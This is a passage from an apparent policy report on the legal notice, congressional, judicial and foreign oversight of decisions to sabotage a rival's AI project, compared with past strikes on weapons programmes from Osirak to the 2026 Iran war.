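Notice endangers an operation when it gives someone who can spoil the operation enough information to do so. Notice to the eight congressional leaders does not reach such a person unless one of them leaks it. An administration can therefore brief the leaders fully before a covert action, and could do the same before a military cyber operation, although section 395 lets it wait. If there is no time beforehand, later notice is lawful, but officials who have prepared a plan for years have little excuse for lacking the time to give notice.

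A government can safely give its target general warnings, because they don't reveal how or when it would attack. It can demand that a rival return a stolen model, state publicly what it would regard as an armed attack, or advise civilians to keep away from military data centres. Early warning does give the rival longer to protect itself, and the attacker must not breach the ban on threats of unlawful force. Patell and Guest's paper on restraint suggests a way to give such warnings more weight. They describe public commitments as a way of "tying hands", because a leader who breaks one loses reputation at home and abroad. A promise to use the US–China channel before any sabotage would work like this, though they caution that a leader might accept a damaged reputation for the prospect of overwhelming power.

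A government cannot expect an operation to work if it warns the target specifically enough to reveal the weakness a cyberattack will exploit, or early enough for a developer to copy the model the government means to destroy. It also cannot report sabotage to the Security Council, before or after the act, and keep it covert. If it strikes openly, it can easily meet its Article 51 duty to report by drafting a letter beforehand and sending it as soon as the strike begins.

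These limits matter most when the attacker fears its rival's intentions. If it instead fears that the rival is about to lose control of a system, a specific warning may be the most useful thing it can send, because the developers can switch the system off more reliably than a foreign saboteur can. The developers may disbelieve the warning or refuse to act on it, and they will probably learn something about how the attacker was watching them. But if they do act on it, sabotage becomes unnecessary.

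## Who can check the decision?

A legislator who learns of a planned attack on a rival's AI project may have no power to stop it. In the United States, Congress can forbid such an attack if it passes a law in time, and the president's advisers can argue against it. Most other checks, including the courts and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, the best-known legal limit on presidential wars, work only after the attack. When an attack lasts a few hours, later checks may lead to punishment for the people responsible or prevent a second attack, but they cannot stop the rival from retaliating.

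| Check | Before a strike that lasts hours | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Law or funding ban | Can forbid the strike | Can forbid further strikes |
| 60-day limit | No effect | Matters only if the fighting continues |
| Vote to end hostilities | Usually too late | The president can veto a binding resolution |
| Intelligence committees | Can object, if the president tells them | Can investigate and cut budgets |
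| Courts | Very unlikely to act | Unlikely to hear the case |
| Government lawyers | Can advise against it | Little role |
| Inspectors general | No power to stop it | Can investigate and report |

### The 60-day limit

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, requires the president to stop using armed forces in hostilities within 60 days unless Congress has authorised the fighting. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the 60 days start when the president reports to Congress or when the report is due, whichever comes first. Since the president has 48 hours to report, unauthorised fighting can last 62 days. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that troops need the time to withdraw safely.

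A three-hour raid on a data centre would end almost two days before the president's 48-hour report to Congress was due under the War Powers Resolution, so the resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities would not constrain it. Congress designed that limit for wars that grow gradually, like Vietnam, and shortening it would make no difference to a raid that ends the same night.

The limit might not restrain a series of raids either. Several administrations have argued that a lull ends hostilities and that the next exchange of fire starts a new clock. Joe Biden justified repeated air strikes on Iranian-backed militias this way over several years. A president could make the same argument for bombing a rival's data centres every few months as the rival rebuilt them. But Anderson notes that earlier administrations generally used this argument only for operations they could present as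 independent of one another. Raids under an announced policy of stopping a rival's superintelligence project would be hard to present that way.

The Resolution does not define "hostilities", and presidents have read the word narrowly in other ways too. When the bombing of Libya passed the deadline in 2011, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that it did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. A missile strike or a remote cyberattack on a data centre would also expose few Americans to enemy fire. Koh's argument would be weaker, however, if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, because the risk of escalation would be greater.

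Donald Trump used a different argument in the 2026 war with Iran. On the day the limit expired, he wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. American forces were still blockading Iranian ports. Anderson finds the claim hard to defend, because the Resolution also covers situations where involvement in hostilities is clearly imminent. Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* agrees that the reading is mistaken but traces it to the opportunism of earlier presidents.

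According to NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026), one part of the Resolution recognises only three grounds on which a president may send forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States or its forces. A preventive strike on a laboratory would fit none of them unless Congress had approved it. But presidents treat this part as a non-binding statement of Congress's opinion.

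### Votes and money

The War Powers Resolution originally gave Congress a quick way to end a war. Under the U.S. Code, forces "shall be removed by the President if the Congress so directs by concurrent resolution", which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot bind the executive without giving the president a chance to veto, so administrations now treat these resolutions as symbolic. In June 2026 both chambers passed one on Iran, the first since 1973 according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026), and Trump ignored it.

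A joint resolution has the force of law, but the president can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If every senator votes, 34 of the 100 are enough to let the president continue, even though the Constitution was supposed to require a majority for war.

Control of money gives Congress more leverage, because presidents need the annual defence bills and find them hard to veto. In 1973 Congress forced an end to the American bombing of Cambodia by cutting off the funds. But a single strike on a data centre needs no new money, because the armed forces already have the missiles and pay the hackers' salaries. To stop it, Congress would need to have passed a ban beforehand, for instance by forbidding the use of any funds to attack a foreign AI project without congressional approval. A president might still call the ban an unconstitutional limit on the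 commander in chief.

Officials have also found ways around such bans. In 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Nicaraguan contras' war. Ronald Reagan's White House staff then funded the contras with donations from foreign governments and profits from secret missile sales to Iran.

Voting to fund a war can even help the president claim that Congress authorised it. The Clinton administration argued that Congress had authorised the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia by funding it, although under the War Powers Resolution funding alone does not imply consent. Anderson therefore advises legislators who oppose a war to state in every defence bill that the funding does not authorise it.

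### Committees that oppose a covert action

The congressional intelligence committees cannot veto a covert action, but the U.S. Code allows them to require any agency to hand over information about it, including its legal basis. They can also question officials in closed hearings, press the president in private, and try to cut the operation's funding from the next budget.

Private pressure sometimes works. In 2004 *Time* reported that the Bush administration had scaled back a plan to secretly help favoured candidates in Iraq's coming election after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, objected. Her influence depended on learning of the plan early and on the president being willing to listen.

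Committee members whose private objections fail have few other options. Since 1976, Senate rules have allowed the chamber to publish secret information over the president's objection, but it has never done so. Revealing a plan to sabotage a Chinese laboratory would probably stop the operation, but China would also learn that the United States had been preparing to attack, which might cause the crisis the member had hoped to avoid.

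Members may also be unable to judge what the president tells them. In July 2003, after the Bush administration had briefed him on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the restrictions kept him from consulting his staff. If the president told the eight leaders that a rival was weeks from automated AI research, they would likewise have to decide whether to object without consulting any AI specialists of their own.

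### Why American courts decline

US courts have usually dismissed lawsuits over war powers without deciding whether the president broke the law. They rely mainly on two doctrines. Standing requires a plaintiff to show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. The political question doctrine keeps judges out of matters that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches, or that judges have no workable legal standard to decide.

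In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), Representative Ron Dellums and 53 other members of Congress asked a federal court to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without congressional approval. Judge Harold Greene rejected the government's claim that the president alone decides whether an offensive is a war, and he accepted that the members had standing. But he dismissed the case as premature because only about a tenth of Congress had sued, and he thought a court should wait until a majority asked for its help. Congress authorised the war the following month.

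*Campbell v. Clinton* (2000) arose from the 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The House had refused to declare war, refused to order a withdrawal and tied 213 to 213 on authorising the air campaign. Congress then funded it. Representative Tom Campbell and other members sued, arguing that Bill Clinton had broken both the Constitution and the 60-day limit. The appeals court in Washington held that they lacked standing because Congress could have protected its own powers by forbidding the bombing or cutting off the money. The judges disagreed about whether courts could decide such a case. Laurence Silberman thought there was no workable test for when a war begins, but David Tatel thought judges could determine whether the bombing amounted to war.

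The two rulings leave opponents of a war with a remedy they can rarely use, because they must get Congress to pass a law and the president can veto it. Courts have left room to intervene when Congress as a whole clearly opposes the president, a situation Anderson calls a "constitutional impasse". He adds that the Supreme Court narrowed the political question doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) by holding that courts must decide whether a president's conduct violates a statute, even in foreign affairs.

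The war with Iran has brought new attempts to challenge the use of force in court. *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed in July 2026 that the House itself sue. NIAC Action, an Iranian-American organisation, sued in September on behalf of members whose relatives had suffered in the bombing. *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (Common Dreams) reports that eight Iranian civilians joined the case in November. They want a ruling that the war is unconstitutional, which would mainly help future cases because it would come too late for the people already killed.

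A brief attack on an AI project would be harder to challenge in court than any of these wars. Experts at a discussion summarised in Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) agreed that American service members have the best claim to standing, because an unlawful war endangers them. An officer who disrupts a training run remotely is not in that danger. Nobody can sue in time to stop a secret operation. The foreign owners could sue after an open one, but they would probably fail, as the owners of the bombed Sudanese factory did in 2010.

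### Lawyers and inspectors general

Unlike judges, government lawyers see the plan before the attack. But the president can overrule even the Office of Legal Counsel. *The New York Times* reported in June 2011 that the office's acting head and the Pentagon's general counsel both thought the bombing of Libya amounted to hostilities. Barack Obama sided with Koh and the White House counsel instead.

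Secrecy also protects weak legal advice from outside criticism. The Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026) asked the administration to publish any opinion behind its claim that the Iranian hostilities had ended. Lawyers who advise on a covert attack know that other specialists may not read their reasoning for decades, if ever.

Inspectors general investigate waste and wrongdoing within their own agencies. The CIA's inspector general could examine whether officers who sabotaged a laboratory had stayed within the president's finding, but could not order them to stop. The CIA director can block such an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must then tell the intelligence committees why. The president can remove inspectors general, but the law requires 30 days' notice to Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than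 a dozen others without giving that notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

### Britain, Germany and China

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the domestic service MI5, the foreign service MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ. The prime minister nominates its nine members from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee can normally examine a particular operation on its own initiative only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. It therefore has no chance to stop sabotage, and the prime minister can block a later review by withholding agreement.

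Ministers can also withhold some information from the committee, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports. After a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria in 2015, the committee investigated the intelligence that had identified him as a threat. In 2017 it complained that the government had not given it documents that the committee considered relevant. The American committees are much stronger because they have a right to learn of most covert actions in advance, and they directly influence the agencies' budgets.

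Germany's Federal Constitutional Court hears disputes over military deployments. In 2008 it ruled that the government should have sought the Bundestag's consent before German crews flew on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the court had refused to intervene in March 2003, so its ruling came five years after the flights. China's constitution lets the legislature's Standing Committee supervise the Central Military Commission, though the Communist Party controls both. Chinese law also bars citizens from suing over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.

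### Proposals for stronger American checks

In their paper on restraint, Patell and Guest want Congress to scrutinise any US first strike more closely before it happens. They define a first strike as an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A raid on one Chinese data centre would not meet this definition, because China could still retaliate. But the legislation they propose would cover such a raid, because it would ensure that Congress is consulted before the United States starts using force against any foreign state.

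Patell and Guest's second proposal is to end "waived" status for weapons derived from AI. The defence secretary can give this status to some special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. The secretary can then leave details out of the regular reports and inform only the chair, the senior minority member and two staff members of each relevant committee. Without waived status, more legislators could question a new means of attack while it was still in development, long before a president wanted to use it.

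The third set of changes would tighten the rules on covert action. Congress would replace the duty to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed number of days, and abolish the president's option to keep restricting access to a finding after 180 days. It would also extend notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action might amount to a use of force. These changes would let more people object, but none of those people could veto the operation. An earlier attempt to tighten the rules, after the Reagan scandal, led George H. W. Bush in 1990 to become the first president to veto an intelligence authorisation bill, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*.

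Congress has considered broader reforms several times without enacting them. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, from Senators John McCain and Tim Kaine, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict". The bill defined this as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with new AI technology could fall outside this definition because it involves no human members of the armed forces or because the president expects it to end within days. The bill would therefore have missed the kind of attack that gives Congress the least time to react. Its exception for covert operations would also have excluded most sabotage.

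The National Security Powers Act of 2021 would have come closer to solving the problem by cutting the 60-day limit to 20 days and counting lethal force as hostilities even when American forces used it remotely or intermittently. But its definition of hostilities still excluded covert action intended to have only non-lethal effects, such as corrupting a training run. Patell and Guest suspect that such bills fail partly because they bundle several contentious reforms. They expect that a narrow duty to consult would be more likely to pass than a requirement for prior consent.

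Patell and Guest accept these limits for the sake of American security. A rival that expects the United States to use powerful AI against it may attack first. But the rival cannot be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one aggressively. Visible limits on the president might lower the rival's estimate of the danger enough to make it wait. Patell and Guest compare this with the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

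The objection that a larger role for Congress would weaken deterrence applies only to threats to strike first. It need not weaken threats to retaliate after an armed attack, because Congress could leave the president's power to repel attacks unchanged. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), however, the United States would have to choose between deterring rivals from building superintelligence and reassuring them about its own superintelligence.

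It is also doubtful that a president would obey the limits. The paper's mathematical appendix models a state that promises restraint while it is gaining a decisive advantage, and a rival that must decide whether to attack before the advantage arrives. An aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. If it values dominance at 100 and expects to lose 30 in reputation and domestic support by defying Congress, it will break the promise and be 70 better off. In the basic version of the model, the rival also learns nothing about the state's intentions from the promise, because an aggressive state has as much reason to make it as a peaceful one.

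Patell and Guest concede much of this. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and they accept that a dominant country might no longer care what others thought. They claim only that several measures together may be enough. They do not show that restraint would work better than preserving a balance of AI capabilities, or that a decisive advantage is possible. Some of their measures could also alarm a rival, which might infer from a special rule for AI-derived weapons that the Pentagon was about to have some.

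## How were past attacks on weapons programmes authorised, reported and reviewed?

Since 1981 Israel and the United States have attacked suspected weapons programmes in Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Iran. As far as is known, either a president or a prime minister with a group of ministers made each decision, and no legislature voted beforehand. In some cases the attacker wrote to the UN the same day, while in others it said nothing for a decade or more. No court in either country has ruled on whether any of these attacks was lawful.

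### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and Israel expected Iraq to have those bombs within a few years. He had no evidence that Iraq was about to attack. He wanted to strike before the reactor started running, which was due to happen in a few months, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

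In October 1980, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, asked his cabinet to approve an attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Ministers reportedly approved it by ten votes to six and left the date to a small group, although the heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence objected. Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, heard of the plan and wrote to Begin in May 1981 to argue against it. Begin postponed the raid because he feared a leak, then went ahead four weeks later. People inside the Israeli government had argued about the raid for months, but Israel didn't warn the United States, which had sold it the aircraft for self-defence.

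Israel announced the raid the next day and told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence. On 19 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, condemning the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also recognised Iraq's right to peaceful nuclear development, declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation.

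The American vote for the resolution is a difficult precedent for anyone who wants to justify attacking a rival's AI project. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, the United States saw no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and held that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not in itself a sufficient reason to use force against it. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the Council a narrower reason, saying that the US judgement rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On her account, a state that had exhausted them might have had a better case.

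After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the Reagan administration delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel. The closest thing to a review in Israel was the general election three weeks after the raid, which Begin's party won.

Historians still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's programme or sped it up. International inspectors had found no sign that Iraq was diverting nuclear material, and French technicians working at the site would have made secret plutonium production difficult. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *International Security* in 2011 that Iraq had no committed weapons programme before the raid, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one based on enriching uranium. By 1991 that programme was close to producing a bomb. Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium weapons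 when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making his job easier.

Both sides may be right, because the raid closed one route to a bomb and Iraq then put far more effort into another. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. If a government bombed a rival's best-known AI data centre, the rival might likewise move its research to places that foreign intelligence services had not found.

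### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, where the strike killed a watchman. American officials said the factory had made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX and was linked to Osama bin Laden.

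President Bill Clinton decided with a handful of advisers. Attorney General Janet Reno reportedly doubted that the evidence was strong enough. Clinton told a few congressional leaders shortly before the strike and reported to Congress the day after. On the day of the strike, his ambassador wrote to the Security Council, claiming self-defence under Article 51. The letter described the strikes as a response to the embassy bombings, meant to prevent and deter further attacks. The notice was about as prompt as the law could require, but giving it did not involve any test of the evidence.

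The evidence for the strike was poor. The chemical weapons claim rested largely on one soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. The officials who chose the target did not know that Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman, had bought the factory a few months earlier. Chemists working for Idris later found no trace of the ingredient. The US Treasury froze his American bank deposits, then released them in 1999 after he sued, so it never had to defend its suspicions in court. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request and none went. In 2004 the official commission on the September 11 attacks noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend the strike.

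Idris's company spent about a decade seeking compensation. In 2004, one federal appeals court rejected its claim for the value of the factory. The company also asked courts in Washington to declare that the attack had broken international law and that officials had made false statements about the factory and its owner. The appeals court there dismissed that case in June 2010 because deciding it would have meant judging whether the president was right to treat the factory as a threat, which the majority considered a political question. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed that the company should lose, but his reason was that no law gave it a valid claim.

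If the factory was making only medicine, the strike did not stop any weapons production. Sudan lost one of its main suppliers of drugs for people and livestock, though estimates of how many people died as a result are largely guesswork.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

Israel's attack on Syria is the strongest example for people who think acting first can work. Early in 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at Al-Kibar, where Syria was secretly constructing a reactor with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. American agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush proposed diplomacy instead, and Olmert told him Israel would act.

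Israel's security cabinet approved the attack on 5 September and left the timing to Olmert and two other ministers. Aircraft destroyed the building that night. Olmert had told the opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, beforehand. The secret held until the raid was over, but two weeks later Netanyahu broke the official silence by saying on television that he had known of the operation and supported it. The Bush administration briefed the congressional intelligence committees more fully in April 2008, more than seven months after the raid.

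Israel did not acknowledge the attack until March 2018. It sent no Article 51 report and gave no legal justification. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it did not seek a Security Council meeting. Syria denied having a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up another building. Hardly any government apart from North Korea protested.

Israeli officials said later that silence had made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Assad also denied that the reactor existed, so he could hardly demand justice for its destruction. This calm meant that nobody examined Israel's decision. The only formal inquiry concerned Syria. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took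 no action. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency in 2007, complained that Israel and the United States should have given it their evidence before the bombing.

The evidence was correct, and Syria never rebuilt the reactor. But the target was a single building that Syria could not easily replace, and inspectors found no proof of a second. Other states' muted reaction is weak evidence that they accept preventive strikes, because Israel made no legal claim for them to accept or reject, and many Arab governments disliked Assad.

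### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus identified a computer worm, later named Stuxnet, that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had made it. According to the newspaper, George W. Bush approved the operation and Barack Obama ordered it to continue even after the worm spread beyond its target and his advisers discussed stopping it. One reported aim was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Neither government has acknowledged the operation.

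If the CIA ran the operation, there should be a presidential finding and a notice to Congress, but nobody has published either. Nobody reported the operation to the Security Council, and no state, including Iran, has called it a use of force.

The only known criminal case that followed was about disclosure of the sabotage. General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his conversations with journalists, and Obama pardoned him in January 2017. No public inquiry has examined whether the sabotage itself was lawful or wise.

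A state may be held responsible for sabotage decades later. Corn and Jensen recall that in 1916, while the United States was neutral in the First World War, Germany blew up war supplies at Black Tom in New York harbour. A German-American claims commission held Germany responsible in 1939, and West Germany finished paying four decades later. But the commission existed only because Germany had lost the war and signed a treaty.

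Obama administration officials reportedly believed that Stuxnet had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Some outside experts thought the effect was much smaller, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Outsiders could debate the delay only because inspectors visited Natanz regularly and had recorded Iran removing about 1,000 centrifuges.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and the day before the Israeli attack the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. The threat was therefore better documented than in Iraq or Sudan. In March, however, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building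 a nuclear weapon.

According to Anderson, Israel gave two legal grounds. The first was that it had been in an armed conflict with Iran for years, partly through groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, and that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were therefore military targets. The second was that, even without an existing conflict, Iran's rapid progress and threats to destroy Israel created an imminent and existential danger.

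The United States relied on Israel's right of self-defence as well as its own interests. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) reached the Security Council five days after the American strikes. In it, the US representative wrote that President Trump had authorised the strikes to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, that peaceful measures were exhausted, and that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume Iran would leave a nuclear device unused. She did not say that an Iranian attack was imminent. Her argument about the programme was preventive, because it concerned a weapon that Iran might build and then might use. The letter's long list of earlier Iranian attacks connects that argument to self-defence.

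Iran replied, in a letter published by the United Nations (2025), that the American claim was "legally unfounded" and that the strikes were an act of aggression. Iran's Mission to the United Nations stressed that all three sites were under international safeguards, as Osirak had been. Iran also cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the secretary-general, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). The precedent was apt, but the United States would have vetoed any Council resolution condemning its own attack. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

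Trump reportedly told Republican leaders in Congress about the strikes beforehand, but Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said he learned of them from social media. The written report to Congress followed within 48 hours. On 27 June, three days after a ceasefire, the Senate voted 53 to 47 against a resolution that would have required congressional approval for further attacks. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, declined to say whether the strikes were constitutional. In Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* he called the constitutional law of war powers "inscrutable".

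### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior national security officials were among the first to die. Anderson writes that Trump and Israeli leaders had concluded that nuclear negotiations were at an impasse, but the mediators described progress, and Omani officials expected technical talks the following week. Intelligence agencies had reportedly found no Iranian decision to resume work on a weapon.

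The attack also undercut Trump's claim, quoted in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. Eight months after those strikes, his ambassador cited Iran's efforts to rebuild its programme as one reason for a much larger war. Either the first attack had achieved less than Trump claimed, or it had set the programme back by only a few months.

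Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, within the 48-hour limit, and relied on his own constitutional authority. The Charter requires states to report to the Security Council "immediately", but the US did not send its letter until 10 March. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) described the war as "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran and mentioned, among other things, the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

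The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, developed this theory in a memo on 21 April. The department posted it online but did not send it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). The department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* says that by June 2025 it was clear that earlier efforts to deal with Iran had been "fruitless". Rubinstein argued that the United States did not have to keep reassessing whether force was necessary and proportionate, because the conflict had never stopped.

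Just Security finds this theory unpersuasive, mainly because the existence of a conflict doesn't show who started it lawfully. Russia was already fighting Ukraine before its full-scale invasion in 2022, but that didn't make the invasion legal. The theory also contradicts the administration's earlier statements. Trump declared the 2025 war officially over, and that October the State Department listed it among eight wars he had ended. If the war had continued, the 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities would have run out months before the 2026 attack.

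Trump's claim on 1 May that the new hostilities had ended let him avoid the limit a second time. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* recounts a similar approach during clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, when the Reagan administration reported each exchange of fire to Congress as a separate incident. But the United States later argued before the International Court of Justice that the attacks formed a pattern and that its response should be judged against the whole pattern.

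If the ongoing-conflict theory were applied to AI, a first act of sabotage could supply the legal excuse for the next. Suppose the United States disrupted a Chinese training run, China answered with a destructive cyberattack, and a year later the United States wanted to bomb the rebuilt data centre. Under Rubinstein's theory, American lawyers could call the bombing a new phase of an old conflict, without having to show that an attack was imminent. Chinese lawyers could use the same argument to justify bombing an American laboratory.

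Foreign governments gave the war much less support than they had given the strikes of 2025. According to Anderson, Australia and Canada were the only ones of America's usual partners to endorse it. France, Germany and Britain avoided commenting on its legality and called for negotiations. Britain reportedly refused to let its bases be used because it thought the attack was probably unlawful. China, Russia, Turkey and the UN secretary-general condemned the war. Iran then attacked civilian targets in Gulf states and lost much of the sympathy it might have had.

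The Justice Department's opinion on the war was still secret in June. More than 92 days after the war began, Senator Tim Kaine said the administration "will not let Congress look" at the opinion (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, *Kaine Presses Rubio on Administration’s Refusal to Provide Congress with Legal Justification*). Just Security noted that the administration had, by contrast, released its opinion on the Venezuela raid almost immediately. An administration that chooses which opinions to publish can withhold those that outside lawyers could most easily challenge.

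Congress voted on the war more than a dozen times, at first along party lines. KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026) reports that a resolution to require congressional approval failed in the House by 212 to 219 in the first week. On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to withdraw, by 50 votes to 48. The White House said the measure had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). A truce collapsed in July. The House passed another resolution by 214 to 208, and the Senate blocked its own version a few hours later, according to Reuters' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*.

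The Republicans lost both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war, according to Weiss (2026), in *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump’s authority to launch further Iran strikes*. Sixteen days later, the outgoing Senate rejected a further war powers resolution by 51 votes to 48. *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported an earlier version, opposed this one because it would not go to the president. "It's just a statement from Congress", he told CBS News. Murray, in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, reports that the Democrats are considering limits on funding instead. They take control of the Senate in January, when the war will be ten months old.

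Nobody outside Iran knows what the two campaigns did to its nuclear programme. The IAEA has not inspected the sites bombed in June 2025 since the attack. Its confidential report of 13 November 2026 put Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium at about 441 kilograms, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. That is essentially the agency's estimate from just before the 2025 attack, because it has been unable to check the stock since. With further enrichment, that much uranium would be enough for about ten bombs. The agency also does not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

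The bombing damaged the buildings, but the attackers also lost much of their ability to see what remained. A 14-point memorandum between the United States and Iran in June seemed to open the way for inspections to resume. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead, but that Iran insisted on a final peace deal first. Iran now says that inspections cannot resume while Trump threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. According to Realitatea's *Iranul refuză accesul inspectorilor AIEA la instalațiile nucleare până la încheierea războiului* ("Iran refuses IAEA inspectors access to nuclear facilities until the war ends"), an Iranian official suggested that the agency wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. The US military has offered a $20 million reward for information about the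 programme. In Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* ("Iran against resuming inspections"), the agency's head proposes a gradual return, starting with technical talks and a status report on sites that were not attacked.

### The cases compared

| Attack | Who decided | Notice | Legal ground given | Outside review | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israeli cabinet | Announced the next day | Self-defence | Security Council condemned it | Real reactor; weapons plan disputed | Reactor destroyed; secret programme grew |
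| Al-Shifa, 1998 | US president | Congressional leaders before; Congress and UN within a day | Self-defence after the embassy bombings | Courts dismissed the owners' claims | Never corroborated | Factory destroyed; probably no weapon to stop |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Israeli security cabinet | Opposition leader and US president knew; no report to UN | None | Inspectors examined Syria, not Israel | Right about the reactor | Syria did not rebuild |
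| Stuxnet, disclosed 2010 | Reportedly two US presidents, with Israel | Unknown; no report to UN | None | None in public | Real enrichment programme | Delay of disputed length |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israeli and US leaders | Congress within two days; US letter to UN after five | Self-defence; existing conflict | Senate rejected limits | Real uranium stock; no known decision to build a bomb | Sites damaged; uranium unverified |
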